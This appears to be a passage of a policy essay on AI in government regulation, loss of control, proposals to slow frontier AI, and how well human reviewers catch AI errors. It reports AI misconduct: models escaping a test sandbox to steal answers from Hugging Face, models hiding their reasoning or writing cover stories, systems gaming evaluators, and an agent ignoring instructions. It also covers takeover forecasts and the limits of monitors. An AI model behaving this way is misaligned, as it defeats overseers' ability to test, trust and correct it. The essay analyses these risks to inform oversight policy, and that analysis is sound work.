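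A great deal of misconduct is also legal, so a law-following agent would have no reason to refuse it. Regulators have wide discretion over whom to inspect and which cases to pursue. A director who tells agents to spend less time on a friend's bank may be breaking no law, especially if the director never mentions the friendship. A human examiner who knew about the friendship might still complain, leak or resign. Law-following agents are a much better safeguard against a coup than against the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

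### Who tells the agent what the law is

Someone also has to interpret the law that the agent obeys. The agent could use its own judgement, but it might reach a conclusion that no human lawyer would accept, and then act on it across the whole government. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore facts such as the agent's ability to hide evidence or get a presidential pardon, which could help it win but would not make its conduct legal. Many rules that bind the government never reach a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on.

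American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. If AI agents had to accept these interpretations, a president who wanted something illegal done could first have the lawyers declare it legal. If the agents could reject them, software would be overruling an elected president on a legal question. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require that.

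Judges could settle the question, but then one ruling by a single district judge might change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country. Anyone with a stake in the outcome would have a strong reason to pressure that judge, and even an honest judge could make a mistake that affected every agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

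More than forty scholars discussed the proposal for law-following AI in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report no widespread consensus on the open questions, including whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and how strictly it should obey, since legislators write some rules without expecting anyone to enforce them every time. Some participants feared that placing duties on agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them. But few disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter government AI less than it deters government employees, which makes the case for law-following agents stronger in public agencies than in business.

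### Controlling the AI and controlling the institution

Even agents that never broke the law could leave people without control, depending on what control means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize most writers on the subject for never defining control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, or the lottery, because nobody can win it reliably without cheating.

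They think control requires four things. Suppose a legislature wants its banking regulator to worry less about drug money and more about fraud against pensioners:

- It must be able to set a new goal, which it can do by passing a law.
- It needs a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. If the regulator's agents write all the reports that legislators read, the observing part is weak.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety. A committee with six staff cannot follow 50,000 inspection decisions a year.
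- The regulator and its agents must pursue goals that fit the legislature's. Agents trained to maximise the number of violations found may keep looking where violations are easiest to find.

The legislature could fail on the last three, and so lose control of the institution, even if the regulator's engineers still controlled the AI system and could switch off any agent at any time.

A regulator can also lose control of an AI system without losing its ability to regulate. For example, an agent might start ignoring its instructions and closing cases it should have referred to a person, until examiners noticed a few days later, shut it down and finished the cases themselves. Any claim of "loss of control" should therefore specify who has lost it and at what level, as Chin and colleagues insist. When the imaginary director replaced the examiners, the public lost control of the regulator to the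 director.

People can also lose control without anyone gaining it. In 2025, three AI companies supplied 88% of businesses' paid access to language models through software connections, according to a survey that Chin and colleagues cite. A fault in one company's model could disrupt many organisations at once without benefiting anyone. Chin's earlier paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. They need different precautions because an off switch may help when an agent suddenly goes wrong, but it does little for a regulator with no staff left to take over the work.

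Human staff do not guarantee control either. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag welfare applicants as high-risk, and they wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Chin and colleagues cite the case as an example of an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. But the authorities also had many human officials, who could have objected and stopped the accusations much earlier. Human staff make refusal possible, but they may not know enough to refuse or may not dare to.

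### Would people put up with it?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society in which people lose much of their control while putting up little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls this implausible, arguing that their account includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the ways people notice a threat, organise and push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

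Jedlička also expects the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, to absorb the shock differently from the United States or China. This counts against the claim that disempowerment would be global. Jedlička adds that people may react strongly enough to the prospect of powerful AI to change how companies develop it or governments use it before it arrives, and calls such a turning point a "social singularity".

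Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but they expect governments to use AI to predict unrest and shut it down. Jedlička thinks they treat protest too briefly, which is fair. But Jedlička's historical cases are analogies and don't show how often resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed writers. If strikes work only while employers need the strikers, resistance will be most effective early, when the losses still look small. Jedlička also concedes that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

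Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that institutions will hand control to AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society because organisations had to rebuild their work around them. They expect people to keep control with familiar methods, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, and "least privilege", or giving a system only the access its task requires. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. The large gains in AI capability since they wrote don't refute their claim about how fast institutions change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they object to readers changing their minds about the thesis because one new model was disappointing.

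Least privilege would help the imaginary regulator. If an agent could draft penalties but not issue them, the director would still depend on at least one other person. Slow adoption is less reassuring, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow process. If a regulator took 30 years to lose its examiners, legislators would have longer to notice and react, but if they didn't react, the result would be the same.

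The prediction about jobs is a more direct challenge. If institutions always need people to supervise AI, those people will keep some of the influence that comes from being needed. But institutions will need them only if they can supervise AI well enough to be worth employing. An agency under budget pressure like that on Britain's FCA, which has many more firms to supervise and a flat headcount, may also adopt AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

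### Which parts of the argument hold up

History supports the claim that a state treats people better when it needs them, although Norway suggests that established democratic institutions can partly compensate when it doesn't. Walters locking Nixon's enemies list in his safe is good evidence that officials can block an abuse of power, but the Dutch families wrongly accused of benefits fraud are evidence that officials often don't. Removing nearly all of an agency's staff therefore removes a safeguard that sometimes works, and nobody has shown that another safeguard would fully replace it.

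There is much less evidence that institutions would drift away from people's interests once they stopped needing people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring things such as how complex legislation becomes, how large a part AI plays in the legal system, and whether democratic processes still change outcomes. Researchers could apply the last of these to regulators by measuring how long an agency takes to change its inspections after the legislature gives it new priorities, and comparing agencies that use a lot of AI with those that use little. If the heavily automated agencies responded faster, that would count against the argument.

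AI could plausibly follow bad incentives more effectively than people do when the target is narrow. For example, an agent rewarded for closing cases will probably close a great many. But a government has many conflicting targets, and people can change them. The prediction that humans will permanently lose power worldwide has the least support, because it requires resistance to fail in every country, including those that adopt AI slowly.

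The argument about competition is also weaker when applied to regulators. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist AI to lose to those who adopt it. This is a danger for a bank or an army, and it leads some people to conclude that AI development must slow down. But a banking regulator has no rival to replace it. It could keep 60 of its 400 examiners, protect their jobs by law and require two of them to agree before the director opens or drops a case. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such limits tend to be stopgaps, because people try harder to get around them as they become more burdensome. For the regulator, that pressure would come from the treasury, which pays the 60 salaries, and from banks whose own AI agents work faster than 60 people can follow.

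## The case for slowing AI development first

Sixty examiners could keep up with the banks' AI agents for longer if those agents stopped getting faster and more capable every few months. Some people would therefore slow AI development before deciding how much oversight to hand over. They worry mainly about the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, and about who checks those models, rather than about banks. But an examiner's agent would probably run on one of these models, so doubts about them matter to the examiner too.

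### A ban, a brake and doubts inside the companies

In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. The letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In October 2025 the institute published a stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety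 measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

Employees of AI companies made a milder request in July 2026. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research in case they are ever needed, but did not call for a slowdown yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signatories after about a day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's, and the signatories disagreed about what should follow. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought companies and countries had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no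 plan for one.

By November some employees had more immediate doubts. Madison Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another idea is to keep the strongest models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use could also keep a model away from outside inspectors, if the law required a check only before release.

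Anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are, but named employees share them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on getting AI to pursue what people want) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned over the race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

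### Why oversight by AI looks like a gamble

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports a finding by the AI evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving roughly twice as fast as before, largely because AI now does a bigger share of the development. People cannot check work at that speed, so any check that keeps up will have to use AI too.

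Nobody can yet verify the AI that would do the checking. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July statement as Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Pachocki (2026) explains part of the reason in *An Alien Mind*. Companies already use AI to oversee AI during training, usually by having one model grade another's actions against written principles. This works well on average but is brittle, because a model may not apply what it learned in situations that the training never covered.

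In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models had broken out of a sealed environment where it was testing their hacking skills, got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and stolen the answers to the test. Pachocki notes that the models kept to a rule against manipulating people while violating the spirit of other things they had learned. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. This should worry a regulator choosing an AI agent by its test score, because a high score may mean only that the agent stole the answers.

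Companies also read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less, and some of Madison Mills's sources describe models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said in a lecture in Toronto in November that AI systems can notice a test and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

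Amodei (2026) concludes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. One can infer from this, though Amodei does not claim it, that slower development would reduce people's need to trust AI overseers. It would not remove that need, because Britain's Financial Conduct Authority would still have a billion rows of market data to search each day even if every AI company stopped work tomorrow.

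Slowing AI development would help more with testing. Suppose a regulator needs nine months to test an agent properly, and a better model comes out every three. The regulator would always be approving agents that banks had stopped using. If new models came out every 18 months, each agent could be used for nine months after testing before the next one arrived, and the regulator's staff would have time to learn its particular faults.

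### AI that supervises its successors

The gamble is greatest in recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design and train the next generation of AI. Some people have long counted on those systems to also solve the safety problem. The essay series Situational Awareness predicted that existing research methods would solve part of it and "millions of automated AI researchers" would solve the rest (*IIIc. Superalignment*).

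Pachocki accepts a version of this plan. OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher and wants to work with it on alignment. But he thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. On this view, the best course is to slow down as needed while using AI for safety research and keeping people involved in each round of improvement.

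According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano believes no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems find a solution while rapidly improving themselves. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Fortune it would be "insane" to let AI improve itself and hand over the controls completely if the system "isn't clearly aligned".

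A long chain of supervision can fail even if each link is fairly reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation of AI has a 5% chance of approving a successor with a serious hidden fault. After ten generations, the chance that at least one fault has got through is about 40%. Cutting the chance per generation to 0.5% would reduce the overall chance to about 5%. The real risk could be higher, since a faulty model may be worse at detecting faults, or may even be more likely to approve a successor that shares its own. It could be lower if people examined the models between generations, but they can do that only if generations do not arrive too quickly.

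Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the July statement relied too heavily on oversight of any kind. "Oversight might sound nice, but how does it solve the problem?" Soares asked. An inspector who finds that a superintelligent system is dangerous still has to stop it. thezvi replied that oversight is necessary even if not sufficient. That seems right, because a government is unlikely to order a halt without evidence of danger. Soares was writing about oversight in general, but his objection also applies to an AI inspector, however accurate.

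### How this position judges automatability triggers

Neither Pachocki's essay nor the two statements mention automatability triggers, but their reasoning probably counts strongly against such triggers. A trigger lets companies keep developing dangerous models until AI can do the compliance work cheaply, and the models may cause harm before then.

Christiano's forecasts show how little time there might be. Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens and nobody can stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano as saying that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, and the chance that companies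 build superintelligence in that time at about one in three unless they slow down. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

Suppose Congress today passed O'Keefe and Frazier's sample law on exporting model weights. If engineers took 18 months to build the compliance tool and the Secretary of Commerce took three more months to approve it, the law would take effect a month after that, 22 months from now. On Christiano's figures, that could easily be too late. But his figures are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to test them against.

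The October 2025 statement resembles a trigger in reverse, since the restriction would apply from the start and end when its conditions were met. Under O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger, a company that is slow to help build the tool delays its own regulation, whereas a ban that lifts once a safety test exists would give the same company a strong reason to hurry. Kornbluh describes a milder arrangement, in which Congress gives an agency a deadline for writing rules and default rules take effect if the agency misses it. Congress did this for hazardous waste. Frazier's suggestion of adding a fixed date to a trigger would work in much the same way.

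But the October conditions would be hard to apply. The statement names nobody to decide when scientists broadly agree, whereas a Secretary of Commerce can, at least in principle, check whether a tool's error rate is below 1%. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement feared "endless unachievable gates". Pachocki's proposal is somewhat more practical. Governments would require companies to meet safety standards before continuing to develop more capable models, and outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them. Those auditors would probably need AI too, though Pachocki does not discuss that.

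The complaint about triggers applies to rules meant to prevent catastrophe. If a trigger delayed a new privacy notice or a change to the cash-deposit reporting form by two years, the harm would be small and a later law could mostly repair it.

### Rivals who keep going

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. Companies say much the same about one another. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to cheat whatever the other does. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one lab alone would "change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

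Voluntary slowdowns have happened, but they have been short. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

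Christiano argues that the risk of Chinese theft is a reason to slow down. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got far enough into internal systems to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If China can steal American companies' discoveries, making them faster does not secure a lead. It also makes a later slowdown more dangerous, because a thief could continue development with the stolen methods. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they have fixed their security, which might take six to 12 months. This answers Bessent well on stolen work, but Chinese companies also make their own discoveries. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

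An agreement between governments would deal with rivals more directly. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, doubts the two would agree to a freeze, because neither would accept one unless it could confirm that the other was observing it. Amir prefers to start with limits that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise any lethal strike, since weapons that escalate without permission endanger the army using them.

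Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has less to lose than its rivals from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current places. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but his company's incentive is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write the rules. New York legislator Alex Bores has noted that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

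### Checking that everyone has slowed down

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons in SALT I. The Soviet Union would not allow inspectors in, so each side watched the other with satellites. In SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won’t solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim concludes from this that verification matters more than promises. Amodei's plan has three steps: independent evaluators with the same access as employees, shared safety standards among labs in democratic countries, and international agreements. Kazim considers the evaluators most important because a company can let them in without falling behind its rivals.

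Training an AI model takes a large data centre, which is much harder to hide than the finished model, a file that fits on a few disks. Amir's objection that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor" is true of finished models, but inspectors could still check training. They could ask a developer to log what its chips did and then rerun part of the work themselves. Research from MIRI, mentioned by thezvi, indicates that they would get exactly the same numbers if the developer reported enough detail, so any difference would be a sign of a false log.

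Inspectors would not have to rerun every entry in a developer's log. If the developer had falsified 5% of the entries, rerunning 60 at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. But this would not reveal chips that the developer had not declared. To find those, inspectors would need chip sales records, electricity data and informants.

Inspectors also need to know what to limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and more capable models tend to score lower. Anyone with access to the model and a sample of text can calculate it. But a company could withhold its best model, or train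 one to do badly on the sample while keeping its other abilities.

AI could help with much of the work of overseeing a slowdown, for instance by searching millions of log entries for signs of a hidden training run. Relying on it is a problem if the reason for slowing down is that AI overseers are untrustworthy, but the problem is smaller when a person can check the result. If an AI tool flags an entry, an inspector can rerun the computation it records, and if the tool misses one, a random sample of entries may still catch it. Inspectors have no similar check on an AI tool that decides whether a research project is meant to make models safer or more capable, since the same project may do both. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity for them.

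### What a delay would cost

A slowdown would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a slowdown delays the cure by six months, 50,000 people die who might have lived. Amodei still favours slowing down, and expects progress to seem fast even with a slowdown. Whether that is the right choice depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the extra time would reduce the risk, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

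Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly. Criminals and hostile states will have powerful AI, and companies and governments need the best models available to repair critical systems before someone attacks them. A slowdown that bound only careful developers would leave the defenders worse off. But Pachocki warns against using this argument as "an excuse for recklessness".

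Stopping completely could also delay better tools for oversight. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has usually come with general progress in AI. For example, companies could not monitor a model's written reasoning until they had built models that reason in writing. But the value of extra time depends on what researchers can do with it. A commenter quoted by thezvi thought that a one-year pause in the days of GPT-2 (2019) would have changed nothing. In the commenter's view, AI agents have since made the best safety researchers so much faster that another six months "might decide how this goes".

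Governments could deliberately build better oversight tools, whether or not AI development slows down. Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs, so the centre hardly shows what a serious effort could achieve. O'Keefe and Frazier want governments to pay for compliance tools for a similar reason. More money would help, but it would not guarantee that the tools arrived before the danger.

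### What would change their minds

Supporters of the October statement have set scientific consensus on safety and strong public support as their conditions. Christiano's call to stop work on algorithms would no longer apply once the companies could prevent theft, though the broader fear of a takeover would remain. Pachocki would let companies build more capable models as confidence in their safety grows. Xerxes wants the option of a slowdown until researchers can test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters.

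Their opponents are less explicit about what would change their minds. Bessent said America can't pause because China won't, which implies that a Chinese pause Washington could verify would remove his objection. Amir's doubts also rest on verification, so a reliable way to inspect training should weaken them. Kazim already supports seeking international agreements but does not want human safety to depend on them. People who prefer to build oversight tools while development continues should reconsider if well-funded tools keep missing faults that researchers have planted in models. O'Keefe and Frazier, who accept that some dangers may come before the tools, would have reason to drop the trigger for any danger that clearly came first.

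A trial inspection could settle part of the dispute. An American and a Chinese company could each let inspectors rerun random samples of their training for a year, while a separate team tried to hide extra training from them. If the inspectors found the hidden training, Bessent and Amir would have less reason to call a slowdown unenforceable. If they missed it, supporters of a slowdown would need another way to show that a rival had stopped.

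## Whether human reviewers catch AI mistakes

Human reviewers are useful only if they notice what is wrong and act on it. This applies to inspectors who rerun a developer's training logs, the supervisor who would sign off AI-prepared actions under the Mills Review, the doctors who check acne prescriptions in Utah, and the people whose involvement European law often requires. Each arrangement assumes that the reviewer will correct the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

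People trust AI advice too much in some cases and too little in others. Automation bias can lead them to follow bad advice (an error of commission), as when a bank analyst approves an agent's mistaken closure of an alert. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission), as when an analyst never looks at a suspicious deposit because no filter caught it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI that looks for security flaws in software, describes both errors. People also reject good advice, and a reviewer who does that often enough can make a good system worse.

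### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to disagree with the machine, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

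An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule by having someone click "approve". The second gives officials real discretion, but they often use it badly. London police thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. No policy in the survey defined "meaningful" review. The usual suggestions are to let reviewers override the system, explain its outputs to them and tell them to consider all the evidence. But explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

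Green sees a basic mismatch when an agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

Green's second argument is that a reviewer who can't do the job may be worse than none, because the promise of review makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on the judges' discretion to guard against the program's errors, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green replies that there is no reason to use the program if it isn't allowed to change any sentence.

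Human reviewers also take the blame for the AI's mistakes. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an investigator has to reject 24 of every 25 matches, and one lapse can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Green holds the people who bought the system more responsible than the people who used it.

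Green would require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human review in writing, with evidence that the review works, and to get public approval before using either. This standard is demanding because few agencies have tested their reviewers. But Green's evidence came mostly from older software that produced scores, not from language models that give reasons in fluent prose. It also included an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

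### Caseworkers, teachers and bankers

The most informative recent experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), tested 125 non-profit caseworkers who help Californians apply for food stamps. The researchers gave each caseworker 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and made some wrong on purpose, so that their accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across caseworkers.

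Unaided caseworkers got 51% of the answers wrong. With the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, they got 24% wrong. That is a large improvement, but they would have made far fewer mistakes by copying every chatbot answer.

To measure the effect of a single suggestion, the researchers looked at 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen a wrong one. Without help, caseworkers answered 38% of these questions correctly. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points, to about 20%. Anyone who accepted a correct suggestion was right, so caseworkers must have rejected correct suggestions about 27% of the time. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds because caseworkers abandoned answers they would have got right on their own.

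The caseworkers couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero, and years of experience made little difference. The researchers had asked them not to consult Google or other tools, and the typical question took under 40 seconds. Someone with a policy manual and more time might do better, but many real reviewers have neither.

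People can leave even an obvious mistake partly uncorrected. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10. A list beside it stated which of the five answers were correct. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

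When the mark was too low, teachers' own marks were still 1.4 points off on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.6 points off if they thought an AI had. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the two groups was 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Teachers therefore deferred more to the AI only when it was too severe, which is the kind of error that matters to someone accused of something. Even when they thought a colleague had made the error, teachers who had the correct answer in front of them left nearly half of a three-point error in place.

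Bankers did no better at resisting biased advice from an AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 bank and human-resources staff in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a loan or a job. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

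In a study by EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, participants chose between two applicants at a time with advice from an AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, which does not suggest blind obedience, since a person who ignored the AI would often agree with it by chance. But they followed it just as often when the AI was biased as when it was not. EU Policy Lab concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

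Professionals also turn down good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes experiments in which auditors who first thought about their weakest professional skills became more likely to discount a specialist's sound advice that relied heavily on AI. Auditors who first thought about their strongest skills did not. Judges discount algorithms as well. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a finding that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it. The other 10% do at least as well as the algorithm, so an agency's choice of reviewers may matter a great deal.

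Asking reviewers whether an AI system helps them is less reliable than testing it. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a randomised trial with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials drafted 788 sets of follow-up questions for workers and employers, using AI in some weeks and not in others. All eight called the AI useful, but it saved an average of four seconds a draft, which could easily be due to chance. Quality reviewers who did not know which drafts had involved AI saw no overall improvement.

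The same trial suggests that experiments overstate how well people review AI work. The quality reviewers also compared drafts that officials wrote unaided during the trial with the ones the agency had originally sent for the same claims. They preferred the trial drafts 56% of the time and the originals 26%. The volunteers may have been unusually able, but they also had no backlog and knew that someone was studying their work. Few people who recheck alerts as a routine job work under those conditions.

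### When people improve on the machine

Some studies do find that people improve results. Ferreira and Cermeño León (*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, 2026) randomly gave analysts in Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. Using the algorithm's lists instead of the managers' cut the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that staff and an algorithm complemented each other in a randomised trial in child protection.

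In both cases the people could easily know things that the software did not. A manager knows which analyst is good at mining cases and which is about to go on leave. The child-protection agencies also by law had to find supporting evidence from outside the algorithm before investigating certain reports. An analyst who reads only an AI agent's summary of an alert is in a much weaker position, because everything the analyst knows about the customer came from the agent.

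A second check also adds little if the same things fool both checkers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about doctors who use a language model for second opinions. For example, an agent might wrongly close 200 alerts, which then go to an analyst who normally catches 90% of such mistakes. The analyst would miss about 20 of them if the two err for unrelated reasons, but would miss most of them if most involve forged invoices good enough to fool the analyst too.

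It also matters who takes part in the experiments and what task they do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Several of the other nine used paid online participants, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend. The choice of participants is a fair objection to much of the older literature, but a weaker one to the results from caseworkers, teachers and bankers, who were doing something close to their own jobs.

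Reviewers may also do better if they form an opinion before they see the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In only 67 of 560 assessments did they then change their answer on whether the proportion was above 25%, the threshold that mattered. Of those changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The advice did slightly more harm than good, but it overturned a correct judgement in only 7% of assessments. Time pressure did not raise that rate, though it made the resulting errors larger.

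*Trusting the Tool* says over-reliance can be reduced by measures such as having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer and giving them explanations that are easier to check than the task is to do. Such an explanation would cite the exact paragraph of a bank statement rather than offer three fluent paragraphs about the customer's risk profile. Deciding first is not a complete solution, though. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* mentions a 2014 trial in which a related technique, meant to make medical students question their first thoughts, failed to reduce diagnostic errors.

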